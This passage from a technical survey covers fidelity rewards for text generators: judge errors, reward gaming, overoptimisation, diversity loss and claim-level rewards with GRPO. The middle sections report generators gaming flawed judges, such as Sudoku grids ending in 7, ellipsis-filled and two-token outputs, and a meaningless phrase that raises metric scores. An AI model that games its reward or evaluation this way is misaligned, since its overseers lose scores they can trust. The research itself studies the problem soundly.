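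Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how much ambiguous and wrong labels matter. They took 1,749 examples from 14 existing test sets, used language models to pick out suspicious labels, and checked 344 examples by hand. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine judges, and the language model o1 rose from third to second. The procedure may favour language models, because people rechecked a label only if at least one language model had disagreed with it. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a later detection method and compares it with GPT-5.2 and other language models, uses the corrected labels.

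*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the labels in two older datasets. Each model matched the labels 86% to 89% of the time. When both models disagreed with a label, two adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. But the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' reasons before deciding, so the models may have been right less often than these figures suggest. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the annotator labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama on up to 29%.

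Weaker judges are cheaper, which matters because training can require many judgments. Roit and colleagues' main training run scored 640,000 summaries (32 at each of 20,000 steps). *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that a 770-million-parameter checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. Seo and colleagues also consider small checkers the practical choice for rewards, but they found that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version did much worse than o1 on claims that require combining several facts.

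### Raising a score without improving the text

Agreement figures measure how a judge scores ordinary text. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for changes that raise a summary's score without making it more factual. They started with pairs of summaries, one with an error and one in which a person had corrected it. Adding random sentences from the source to the faulty summary often raised its score as much as the correction did, even though the error remained.

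The researchers then searched high-scoring summaries for common word pairs and combined them into the meaningless fragment "the document discusses". On its own, this fragment scored at least 0.2 points higher than real summaries on four metrics, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Appending it or a similar phrase to a summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory", and 0.49 to the same claim with the fragment attached.

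These phrases hardly affected the scores GPT-4o-mini gave as a judge, but the model relied partly on its own knowledge. When the researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. A reward based on such a judge's scores would sometimes favour true statements that the source doesn't support over false ones that it does.

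Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a generator on any of these scores. They found the phrases by hand, using a simple word count, whereas reinforcement learning tries hundreds of thousands of outputs and makes whatever scores well more likely.

### Three ways a reward goes wrong

Pang and colleagues trained generators against learned judges and identified three flaws in a judge's training data that lead to reward gaming. The data may have wrong labels, contain patterns that happen to go with good text, or lack some kinds of text. They used Sudoku to isolate each flaw, because its rules define exactly which outputs are correct. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and writes the rest. A classifier trained on valid and invalid grids estimates the probability that the result is valid, and that probability is the reward.

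| Flaw in the judge's training data | Judge's test accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels on invalid grids ending in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last row | 99.9% | about 0.96 | 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, 500 of the million training grids were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The judge learned to treat a final 7 as a sign of a valid grid, and it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. Its test accuracy couldn't reveal the mistake, because the test grids came from the same data and had the same wrong labels. A generator with ordinary training completed 74.7% of grids correctly. It was then trained to earn the judge's reward, which was meant for grids with every remaining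 cell filled in correctly. A 7 in the last cell was enough to get the reward, and soon about 85% of the outputs ended in 7.

All the labels in the second experiment were correct. The invalid grids were random, so 99.9% of them had a repeated number in the last nine cells, and checking those cells was almost enough to tell valid grids from invalid ones. The generator learned to avoid repeating numbers there. In the first 1,500 training steps, 93% of its outputs without such a repetition were invalid, yet the judge gave these invalid grids an average score of 0.98.

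The third judge was trained only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers. Its training had not determined how it should score grids with other endings, and the generator shifted towards producing them.

These experiments made gaming easy, because Pang and colleagues planted the flaws, used tiny networks, and set the KL penalty to whatever gave the highest reward. Their other experiments used real data. For Chinese–English translation, they trained a judge on translations in which experts had marked the errors, and used its score for each word as the reward. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as free of error. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training. In another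 run, the model favoured the word "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the judge's training data and is correct there about 95% of the time. One translation began "the newspaper in ankara has been able to conduct the military information".

One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a summariser on AgreeSum, a task in which one summary must be faithful to every article in a group. The judge was a classifier with 79% accuracy on held-out examples, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens (words or word pieces). After training, over 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer. The lack of such short summaries in the judge's training data is one possible explanation. Another is that a reward for fidelity alone favours near-empty text even when the judge is perfect.

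The last experiment used BLEURT, a translation metric trained on expert ratings, as the reward for German–English translation. The average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more and more repetitive. Only 0.02% of BLEURT's training examples were very repetitive (more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats), so it had hardly learned to penalise repetition. Early in training, very repetitive translations of long passages scored 42.7 on average, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition.

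### Why test accuracy does not protect a reward

The test error of a judge and its error during training are averages over different texts:

$$\text{test error} = \sum_y q(y)\, e(y), \qquad \text{error in training} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, e(y)$$

Here e(y) is 1 if the judge is wrong about text y and 0 otherwise, q(y) is y's share of the test set, and π_θ(y) is the probability that the generator writes y. Training doesn't change q, but every step shifts π_θ towards texts with high scores.

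Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 to one kind of bad text and 0.5 to everything else. The bad text makes up 0.1% of both the test set and the generator's outputs before training, so the mistake lowers the judge's test accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the bad text by e^(0.5/β). Its share of the output grows to 1.2% at β = 0.2, 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05.

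Training amplifies a judge's wrong acceptances, because the generator learns to write more of the bad text that the judge accepts. When the judge wrongly rejects good text, the generator stops writing it and loses some variety or detail. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a strict judge with 90% accuracy can be a safer reward than a lenient one with 99%. For training, the 29% of unsupported sentences that GPT-5 missed in Ding and colleagues' test matter more than its overall accuracy.

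Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any imperfect reward can be gamed in principle. The experiments show that ordinary training methods do find the flaws, even ones that affect only one example in 2,000. Errors are much more common in labels for real text, though scattered errors should do less harm than the wrong Sudoku labels, which all taught the judge the same false rule.

### Limiting how far training goes

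The usual protection is a KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to its starting point, where the judge is more reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well this works. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of outputs labelled by the large one. They then optimised a generator against a small model (the proxy) and tracked its score from the large model (the gold score). The generator's task was to follow general instructions, not to write from a source.

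The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b, which differ between the two methods, describe how fast the gold score first improves and how fast the proxy's flaws eat into the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the second curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

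The slope of the first curve is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times d. The gain has disappeared by d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times the peak's d and 7.4 times its KL divergence. The position of the peak depends heavily on b. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106, and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower b, while a stayed about the same. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger generator gained less from training but exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did.

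Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is normally distributed too, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the true reward on average:

$$\frac{\text{expected true gain}}{\text{proxy gain}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

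With equal variances, each point gained on the proxy raises the true score by half a point, so training against the proxy would never lower the gold score. The gold score did fall, so the proxies must have made systematic errors on the texts that training favoured, much as the Sudoku judges did.

At any given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful if it happens near the gold score's peak, but the proxy score doesn't show where that peak is, so finding it requires a second, better judge or people.

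The penalty also failed to prevent gaming in some of the translation experiments. With BLEURT, repetition increased even under the strongest penalties Pang and colleagues tried, and the ellipses multiplied under a coefficient of 0.1. Pang and colleagues add that the starting model may not be worth staying close to, because AgreeSum has few references to train it on and maximum-likelihood models themselves often give high probability to repetitive or overly short text.

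Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied a family of these methods that includes DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The same curve fit the results, with about half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length, which these methods tend to exploit, changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

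Another way to restrict the generator is to add a discriminator, a second classifier trained to distinguish generated texts from those in the dataset. The generator then has to produce texts that the discriminator classifies as coming from the dataset, as well as earn the reward. The discriminator should easily detect two-word summaries and strings of repeated phrases. Pang and colleagues propose this method but don't test it, and they note that such pairs of networks are hard to train. A discriminator trained on XSum references would also push the generator towards adding unsupported details, because most of those references contain them.

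### Repairing the judge

The alternative is to correct the judge as its mistakes appear. After a round of training, people label the generator's latest outputs, retrain the judge on the new labels, and resume training the generator. In the first Sudoku experiment, a few hundred correct labels on grids ending in 7 would probably have been enough to correct the judge. Pang and colleagues say this approach has been effective so far, provided there is money for enough good labels and enough rounds.

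Subtle errors take a long time to label well. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for each of their suspicious cases. At that rate, one person would need about 670 hours to label 10,000 examples. Their two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases. On FaithBench, first-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and rose only after the annotators discussed their differences. Hurried labels could bring back the first of the three flaws, especially if annotators tend to overlook the same kind of error.

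Several judges should be harder to fool than one, but only if they make different mistakes. The evidence is mixed, as the theory of averaged rewards predicts. In Tamber and colleagues' test with annotated examples, a majority vote of GPT-4o and two open models reached 80.7% on FaithBench, slightly better than the best of the three (79.5%). Adding o3-mini to the vote gave 80.2%, worse than o3-mini alone. Atasoy and colleagues found on adjudication that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini were both wrong in 14 of the 84 cases where both contradicted the label. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment, one meaningless fragment raised scores on four different metrics, so a metric kept out of training isn't a fully independent check on the result.

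Requiring two metrics to agree, as Ye and colleagues did when choosing training pairs, can work better than combining them. Each metric can then exclude texts that the other wrongly scores highly, although errors that both make still get through.

Other recent work changes the judge or the reward. Seo and colleagues generated artificial examples that require several steps of reasoning and trained a small checker on them. The checker improved markedly on difficult claims without getting worse on the rest, though they didn't use it as a reward. Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that copied sentences earn no credit.

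A rule like that only addresses a weakness somebody has already noticed. Pang and colleagues suspect that if they had banned "conduct", the translation model would have shifted to another word, or to a pattern too obscure for anyone to spot. In another run, it had already begun to overuse "in accordance with".

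## Measurements of variety in the output

A model that puts an ellipsis into most of its translations has lost variety as well as quality. Training on even a perfect reward can reduce variety, through the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate variety among several outputs for one source from variety across outputs for many sources. If D is any measure that scores a set of texts,

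$$\text{per source} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across sources} = D(\{o_1, \dots, o_N\})$$

O_i is a set of outputs for source i, and o_i is one output from that set. A model that always describes Michael Dahlquist in the same sentence, but uses different sentences for other people, has no variety per source but plenty across sources. The radiology model that kept writing "no significant interval change" lacked variety across sources.

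### The measures on two pairs of sentences

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the outputs, each scored with the others as references, so a high score means little variety. Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors that a pretrained network assigns to the outputs. Entailment diversity is one minus the average of P(follows) − P(contradicts) over pairs of outputs. It is 0 if the outputs all follow from each other and 2 if they all contradict each other.

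Here are two pairs of outputs for the drummer's table, with the entailment column calculated for a classifier that is certain of its verdicts:

| Outputs | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Entailment diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle" / "Born in Seattle, Dahlquist played the drums" | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| "Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle" / "Dahlquist was a drummer from Chicago" | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.76 | 2 |

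The word-based measures rate the reworded pair as more varied, although both sentences give the same facts. The pair with two cities varies in content, but one of its sentences is wrong. Two outputs that contradict each other can't both be faithful to the source unless the source contradicts itself, so high entailment diversity among descriptions of the same table suggests that some are unfaithful.

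Entropy describes the model's probabilities instead of a sample of its outputs:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is an effective number of outputs. It is 4 for a model that writes four texts with equal probability and 1 for a model that always writes the same text. The Vendi score applies the same idea to a sample. It replaces the probabilities with the eigenvalues of the outputs' similarity matrix, divided by the number of outputs, so near-duplicates count roughly as one output.

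### Why variety and fidelity pull apart

Suppose a description needs ten facts, and for each one the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 and a wrong word 0.1. Choosing the most probable word each time always produces the same correct text. Sampling words with these probabilities produces many different texts, but only 35% of them (0.9^10) have all ten facts right. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of each right word to 0.988 and the share of correct texts to 88%, but removes most of the variety.

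All the extra variety in this example consists of errors. Real text can also vary harmlessly, such as by using "played the drums" for "was a drummer". But random sampling chooses words only by their probability, so a setting that allows more rewording also allows more factual errors, such as naming the wrong city.

Rewards usually reduce variety. In the earlier example with three summaries, the starting model's effective number of outputs was 2.5. At the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the number rises to 2.8, because the reward lowers the probability of the dominant summary, which contains an unsupported claim. It then falls to 2.3 at β = 0.25, 1.8 at β = 0.1 and 1 with no penalty. A reward for fidelity can therefore increase variety if it is mild, but a strong one reduces it. Variety also fell in Choshen and colleagues' translation model, whose next-word entropy decreased during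 training.

### Sampling words that fit the source

Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Focus Attention*, tried to get varied summaries without so many errors. Their network gives every word in the vocabulary a score for how well it fits each source word. At each step, the decoder's attention weights a combine these scores, and the network adds the result to its usual raw scores s:

$$p(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(s_t + \sum_i a_{t,i}\, v_i\Big)$$

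v_i is the list of vocabulary scores for source word i. An auxiliary loss, with the same weight as the likelihood loss, trains the average of these lists to predict which content words appear in the reference. Without that loss, focus attention didn't help. On XSum, a model built from the pretrained network RoBERTa had a ROUGE-1 of 41.5 without focus attention, 41.3 with focus attention alone and 42.2 with the auxiliary loss as well. Like the likelihood loss, the auxiliary loss also rewards unsupported words in the reference.

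When each model wrote one summary per article, the average entailment score rose from 39.1 to 41.3 for the RoBERTa model and from 43.6 to 44.8 for one based on PEGASUS. The second increase wasn't statistically significant.

Focus sampling uses the same scores to create variety. Before writing a summary, the program draws 10,000 word pieces that fit the article, adds the most common words, and bans the rest of the vocabulary. Beam search then writes the summary. Aralikatte and colleagues compared this with top-k sampling, which draws each word from the 640 most probable, and nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of words with a total probability of 95%. Each method wrote ten summaries per article, and all the models in this table had focus attention:

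| Method | RoBERTa: different summaries | Entailment | PEGASUS: different summaries | Entailment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k | 9.99 | 20.3 | 9.98 | 28.5 |
| Nucleus | 9.99 | 18.0 | 9.99 | 23.2 |
| Focus | 1.61 | 34.3 | 2.77 | 33.6 |
| Focus and top-k | 9.99 | 24.3 | 8.99 | 22.8 |
| Focus and nucleus | 9.98 | 25.9 | 9.98 | 24.8 |

Aralikatte and colleagues conclude that focus sampling is the better way to produce diverse and faithful summaries. The table supports the claim about faithfulness but not the one about diversity. Ten attempts with focus sampling gave fewer than three different summaries, and even those were less faithful than the single summary from beam search. Focus sampling used a larger share of distinct words than top-k sampling (3.5% against 2.3% with RoBERTa), but that figure pools the summaries of all the articles, so it mostly measures variety across articles.

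A fairer test compares methods that produce about the same number of different summaries. With RoBERTa, adding focus sampling to top-k sampling raised the entailment score by 4.0 points, but with PEGASUS it lowered the score by 5.7. Nobody rated the sampled summaries by hand, and the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with human judgments (0.44 on 50 examples).

### Contrastive search with a fidelity term

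Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, also report diversity and fidelity together, but their diversity is neither of the two kinds above. It measures how little one text repeats itself. Contrastive search, the method they extended, takes the four most probable next words and penalises any that resemble words already written. Chen and colleagues added a bonus for resembling the source:

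$$\text{score}(v) = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, p(v) - \alpha \max_{w \in \text{output}} \mathrm{sim}(v, w) + \beta \max_{w \in \text{source}} \mathrm{sim}(v, w)$$

The ordinary method had α = 0.6 and β = 0, and the new one had 0.3 for both. (This β isn't the weight of a KL penalty.)

The penalty on repetition can cause hallucination. In one example, contrastive search had already used the name "West Ham" and then wrote "Upton Park", which the article didn't support. Suppose "West Ham" has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 1 to both the output and the source, while "Upton Park" has a probability of 0.3 and similarities of 0.5 to the output and 0.6 to the source. Ordinary contrastive search scores them −0.40 and −0.18, so it picks the wrong name. With the bonus for similarity to the source, the scores are 0.20 and 0.15, so the search picks the right one.

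These are the results for OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model, on CNN/DailyMail. The last column is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct within a summary.

| Method | FEQA | Lack of repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable word | 42.5 | 83.6 |
| Nucleus sampling | 22.8 | 92.3 |
| Contrastive search | 40.8 | 94.2 |
| With fidelity term | 52.0 | 93.2 |

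Lowering α without the bonus never raised FEQA above 42.5, so the bonus was responsible for most of the gain. Since FEQA did badly in Pagnoni and colleagues' test of factuality metrics, the human comparison is better evidence, though it covered only 60 summaries. The new method got over 60% of the votes for fidelity, more than twice as many as contrastive search. Chen and colleagues didn't measure copying, which a bonus for resembling the source should encourage.

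Variety fell much more in a small dialogue model. The model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, improved its Q² fidelity score from 25.4 to 32.1, but its score for lack of repetition fell from 86.8 to 56.5.

### Variety before and after reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues trained summarisers on Reddit posts, first by maximum likelihood on human-written summaries and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is a model's prediction of which summary people would prefer. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. These are the scores for a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, where the distinct-run measure averages runs of one to five words and adjusts for length:

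| Measure | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct runs, per source | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Embedding distance, per source | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Distinct runs, across sources | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance, across sources | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, on distinct runs, so the model had almost stopped varying its summaries of a given post. It still wrote different summaries for different posts. Smaller OPT models also lost some variety across posts. In the 125-million-parameter model, embedding distance fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

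Kirk and colleagues also tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Higher penalties reduced variety among summaries of the same source and generally made the summaries worse. This is the opposite of what the formula for the optimum implies, since a very high penalty should return the model to its varied starting point. Training had presumably stopped well short of that optimum, so developers can't count on the penalty to preserve variety.

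Reinforcement learning isn't always the stage that does the damage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-word predictions and of whole outputs differently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed variety through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released it at every stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives their results for news summaries, with embedding distance before distinct runs in each cell:

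| Stage | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| After supervised training | 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.58 |
| Then DPO | 0.08 / 0.53 | 0.08 / 0.51 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 0.07 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0.48 |
| Base model with reinforcement learning only | 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.65 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the finished model's wording was more varied than the base model's, while its meaning was much less so. A developer who measured only distinct runs would have missed the loss. (Distinct runs can also rise because a model stops repeating itself within a text.)

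Reinforcement learning after DPO had little further effect on variety. However, its rewards were for tasks with checkable answers, and a reward for faithful summaries might have reduced variety more.

The source of the supervised data also mattered. Averaged over all the tasks, a sister model that learned from the reasoning of only two other models lost 62% of its variety at that stage, while the model in the table, which had more sources, lost 38%. In the results of Karouzos and colleagues, making the sister model answer without reasoning first raised the embedding distance of its CNN/DailyMail summaries from 0.09 to 0.22, which contradicts their own claim that this recovered no variety. Quality fell sharply, however, so much of the recovered variety may have been bad summaries.

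### When the loss matters

Faithful descriptions of a small table have little variety to lose, because the content is fixed and only the wording and order of the facts can change. Most readers also see just one description. Summaries of a news article can vary more, since two faithful summaries can select different facts.

Some of the decline in variety comes from producing fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured this on tasks with checkable answers by recalculating variety among only the correct outputs. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the decline remained, so the rest came from removing wrong answers. On one programming test, less than 10% remained. They couldn't do the same for summaries, so it is unclear how much of the decline in the table above came from dropping unsupported claims and how much from dropping good alternatives.

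Variety can also help fidelity when a program chooses among several candidate outputs. Ladhak and colleagues got very faithful headlines by picking the best of four candidates for each article, which works only if the candidates differ. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by 0.4. The reasoning model started out far more accurate, and its 16 answers were nearly identical.

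Users who make open-ended requests may want varied content for its own sake. On prompts about contested values, the reasoning model's output had 78% less variety than the base model's, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that such a model may impose one perspective. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. A judge that compares one story from each model at a time cannot detect repetition across a model's stories.

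### Rewarding variety directly

Researchers have therefore started to include variety in the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sample eight responses to a prompt and multiply the quality score q of each one by the share of the others that differ from it:

$$r(y_i) = q(y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

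d is 1 if a classifier judges that the two responses differ in meaning and 0 if they don't, so rewording earns nothing. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two keeps 2/3 of its quality score and the others keep all of theirs.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general requests. Their comparisons included DivPO, a form of DPO that prefers the most unusual of the good responses.

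| Training | Different answers per prompt | Distinct four-word runs | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| GRPO, quality times variety | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Ordinary GRPO cut the number of different answers by 61% but barely changed the number of distinct word sequences. Olmo's summaries showed the same split between meaning and wording. The new reward restored the variety and had the highest win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. The win rate is a more independent test of this reward than the count of different answers, which is generous to it because the classifiers in the benchmark and the reward were trained on the same human labels.

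Li and colleagues didn't test fidelity to a source, where multiplying quality by variety could favor a wrong output. Suppose seven of eight outputs for the drummer's table name Seattle and one names Chicago. Each correct output differs from only one of the other seven, so even with a perfect quality score it earns 1/7, or 0.14. The wrong one differs from all seven, so with a quality score of 0.2 it earns 0.20, and training would make Chicago more likely. The reward is safe here only if unsupported outputs get a quality score of zero or close to it, as wrong answers do in the mathematics problems on which Li and colleagues also improved both accuracy and variety.

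*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead rewards variety only above a quality threshold. Its method, MoDA, gives the model six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and rewards each response for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. Without a role, the model behaves as usual, which suits factual questions with one right answer. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. Across four open-ended tests, embedding distance reached 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO, while average accuracy on general tests rose by 10.3 points over the starting model. Embedding distance was also part of the reward, so MoDA's higher score on that measure partly reflects training for it.

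The threshold blocks the Chicago output only if it is high enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets it for each prompt from five responses by the starting model:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

s is the quality score and α is a constant. If four of the five responses score 0.9 and one, with the wrong city, scores 0.2, the threshold is only 0.34 even at α = 1. Another unsupported output that scored 0.4 would still earn the bonus for being different.

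## Large language models: rewarding support, detail and relevance together

Rewarding support can reduce detail and relevance as well as variety, because a model can raise its share of supported claims by saying little or straying from the question. Since 2025, several groups have therefore trained large language models with rewards that combine support with detail, relevance or both. Most of this work uses claim-level checking and the GRPO training algorithm.

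### Checking an answer claim by claim

An entailment score judges a whole text at once. Claim-level checking, as in the 2023 method FActScore, breaks a long answer into parts:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
2. A search program finds passages that bear on each claim, unless the task already supplies a source.
3. A language model reads each claim beside the passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
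4. The program counts F supported claims out of T, and F/T is the answer's factual precision.

The Grateful Dead sentence about Michael Dahlquist contains roughly three claims: that Dahlquist was a drummer, that Dahlquist played in the Grateful Dead, and that the Grateful Dead were a California band. The table supports only the first. A web search would support two, since the band did come from California. The evidence used in step 2 therefore determines whether a test measures fidelity or knowledge of the world:

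| Test | What the model receives | Evidence for the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Grounding | A request and a document | The document |
| FActScore, open-book | A request for a biography and an article | The article |
| FActScore, closed-book (also called Biography) | A person's name | Wikipedia or the web |
| LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, FactBench, Factory | A question | Mostly web pages |
| CRAG with retrieval | A question and search results | The known correct answer |

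Only FACTS Grounding and open-book FActScore measure fidelity to a source. In CRAG, a model can ignore the search results and still get full marks.

Claim-level checking used to be too slow for reinforcement learning. VeriScore, which searches the web, takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by processing all the claims in parallel and running the checking models on 32 H100 graphics processors. Language models still produce the labels, so the weaknesses of such judges described earlier still apply.

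### How GRPO turns scores into training

Roit and colleagues needed a value network to predict the reward of an unfinished summary. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that network with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of N answers, often four or eight.
2. The reward function scores each one.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average:

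$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

4. It makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

A limit on the last step keeps a single group of answers from changing the model too much. If w is a word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, the word contributes

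$$\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the objective. With ε = 0.2, a word in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a word in a bad answer loses nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each of the rest. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

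Unlike a value network, this comparison doesn't help assign the reward to individual words. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a small error by the checker can cause as large an update as a big difference in reward. Chen and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.

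### Precision, detail and a win over the base model

Their reward for an answer in the required format is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats the base model's answer}]$$

An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward has three terms. The first is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail with diminishing returns, and the third is a bonus for relevance and general quality. To judge the bonus, the base model (the model before this training) writes its own answer to the question and then picks the better of the two.

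A short answer might make five claims, all supported, while a long one might make 40, of which 30 are supported. In this example, only the long answer beats the base model's answer.

| Weights | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.833 | 0.732 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.851 | 0.866 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.175 |

Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with five scores 0.83 and one with thirty scores 0.97.

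The experiments began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Supervised training taught it to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 questions. The researchers then continued either with DPO, on 3,700 pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths, or with GRPO. The table gives averages over six tests, with GPT-4o choosing between each model's answers and the base model's:

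| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Supervised | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
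| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

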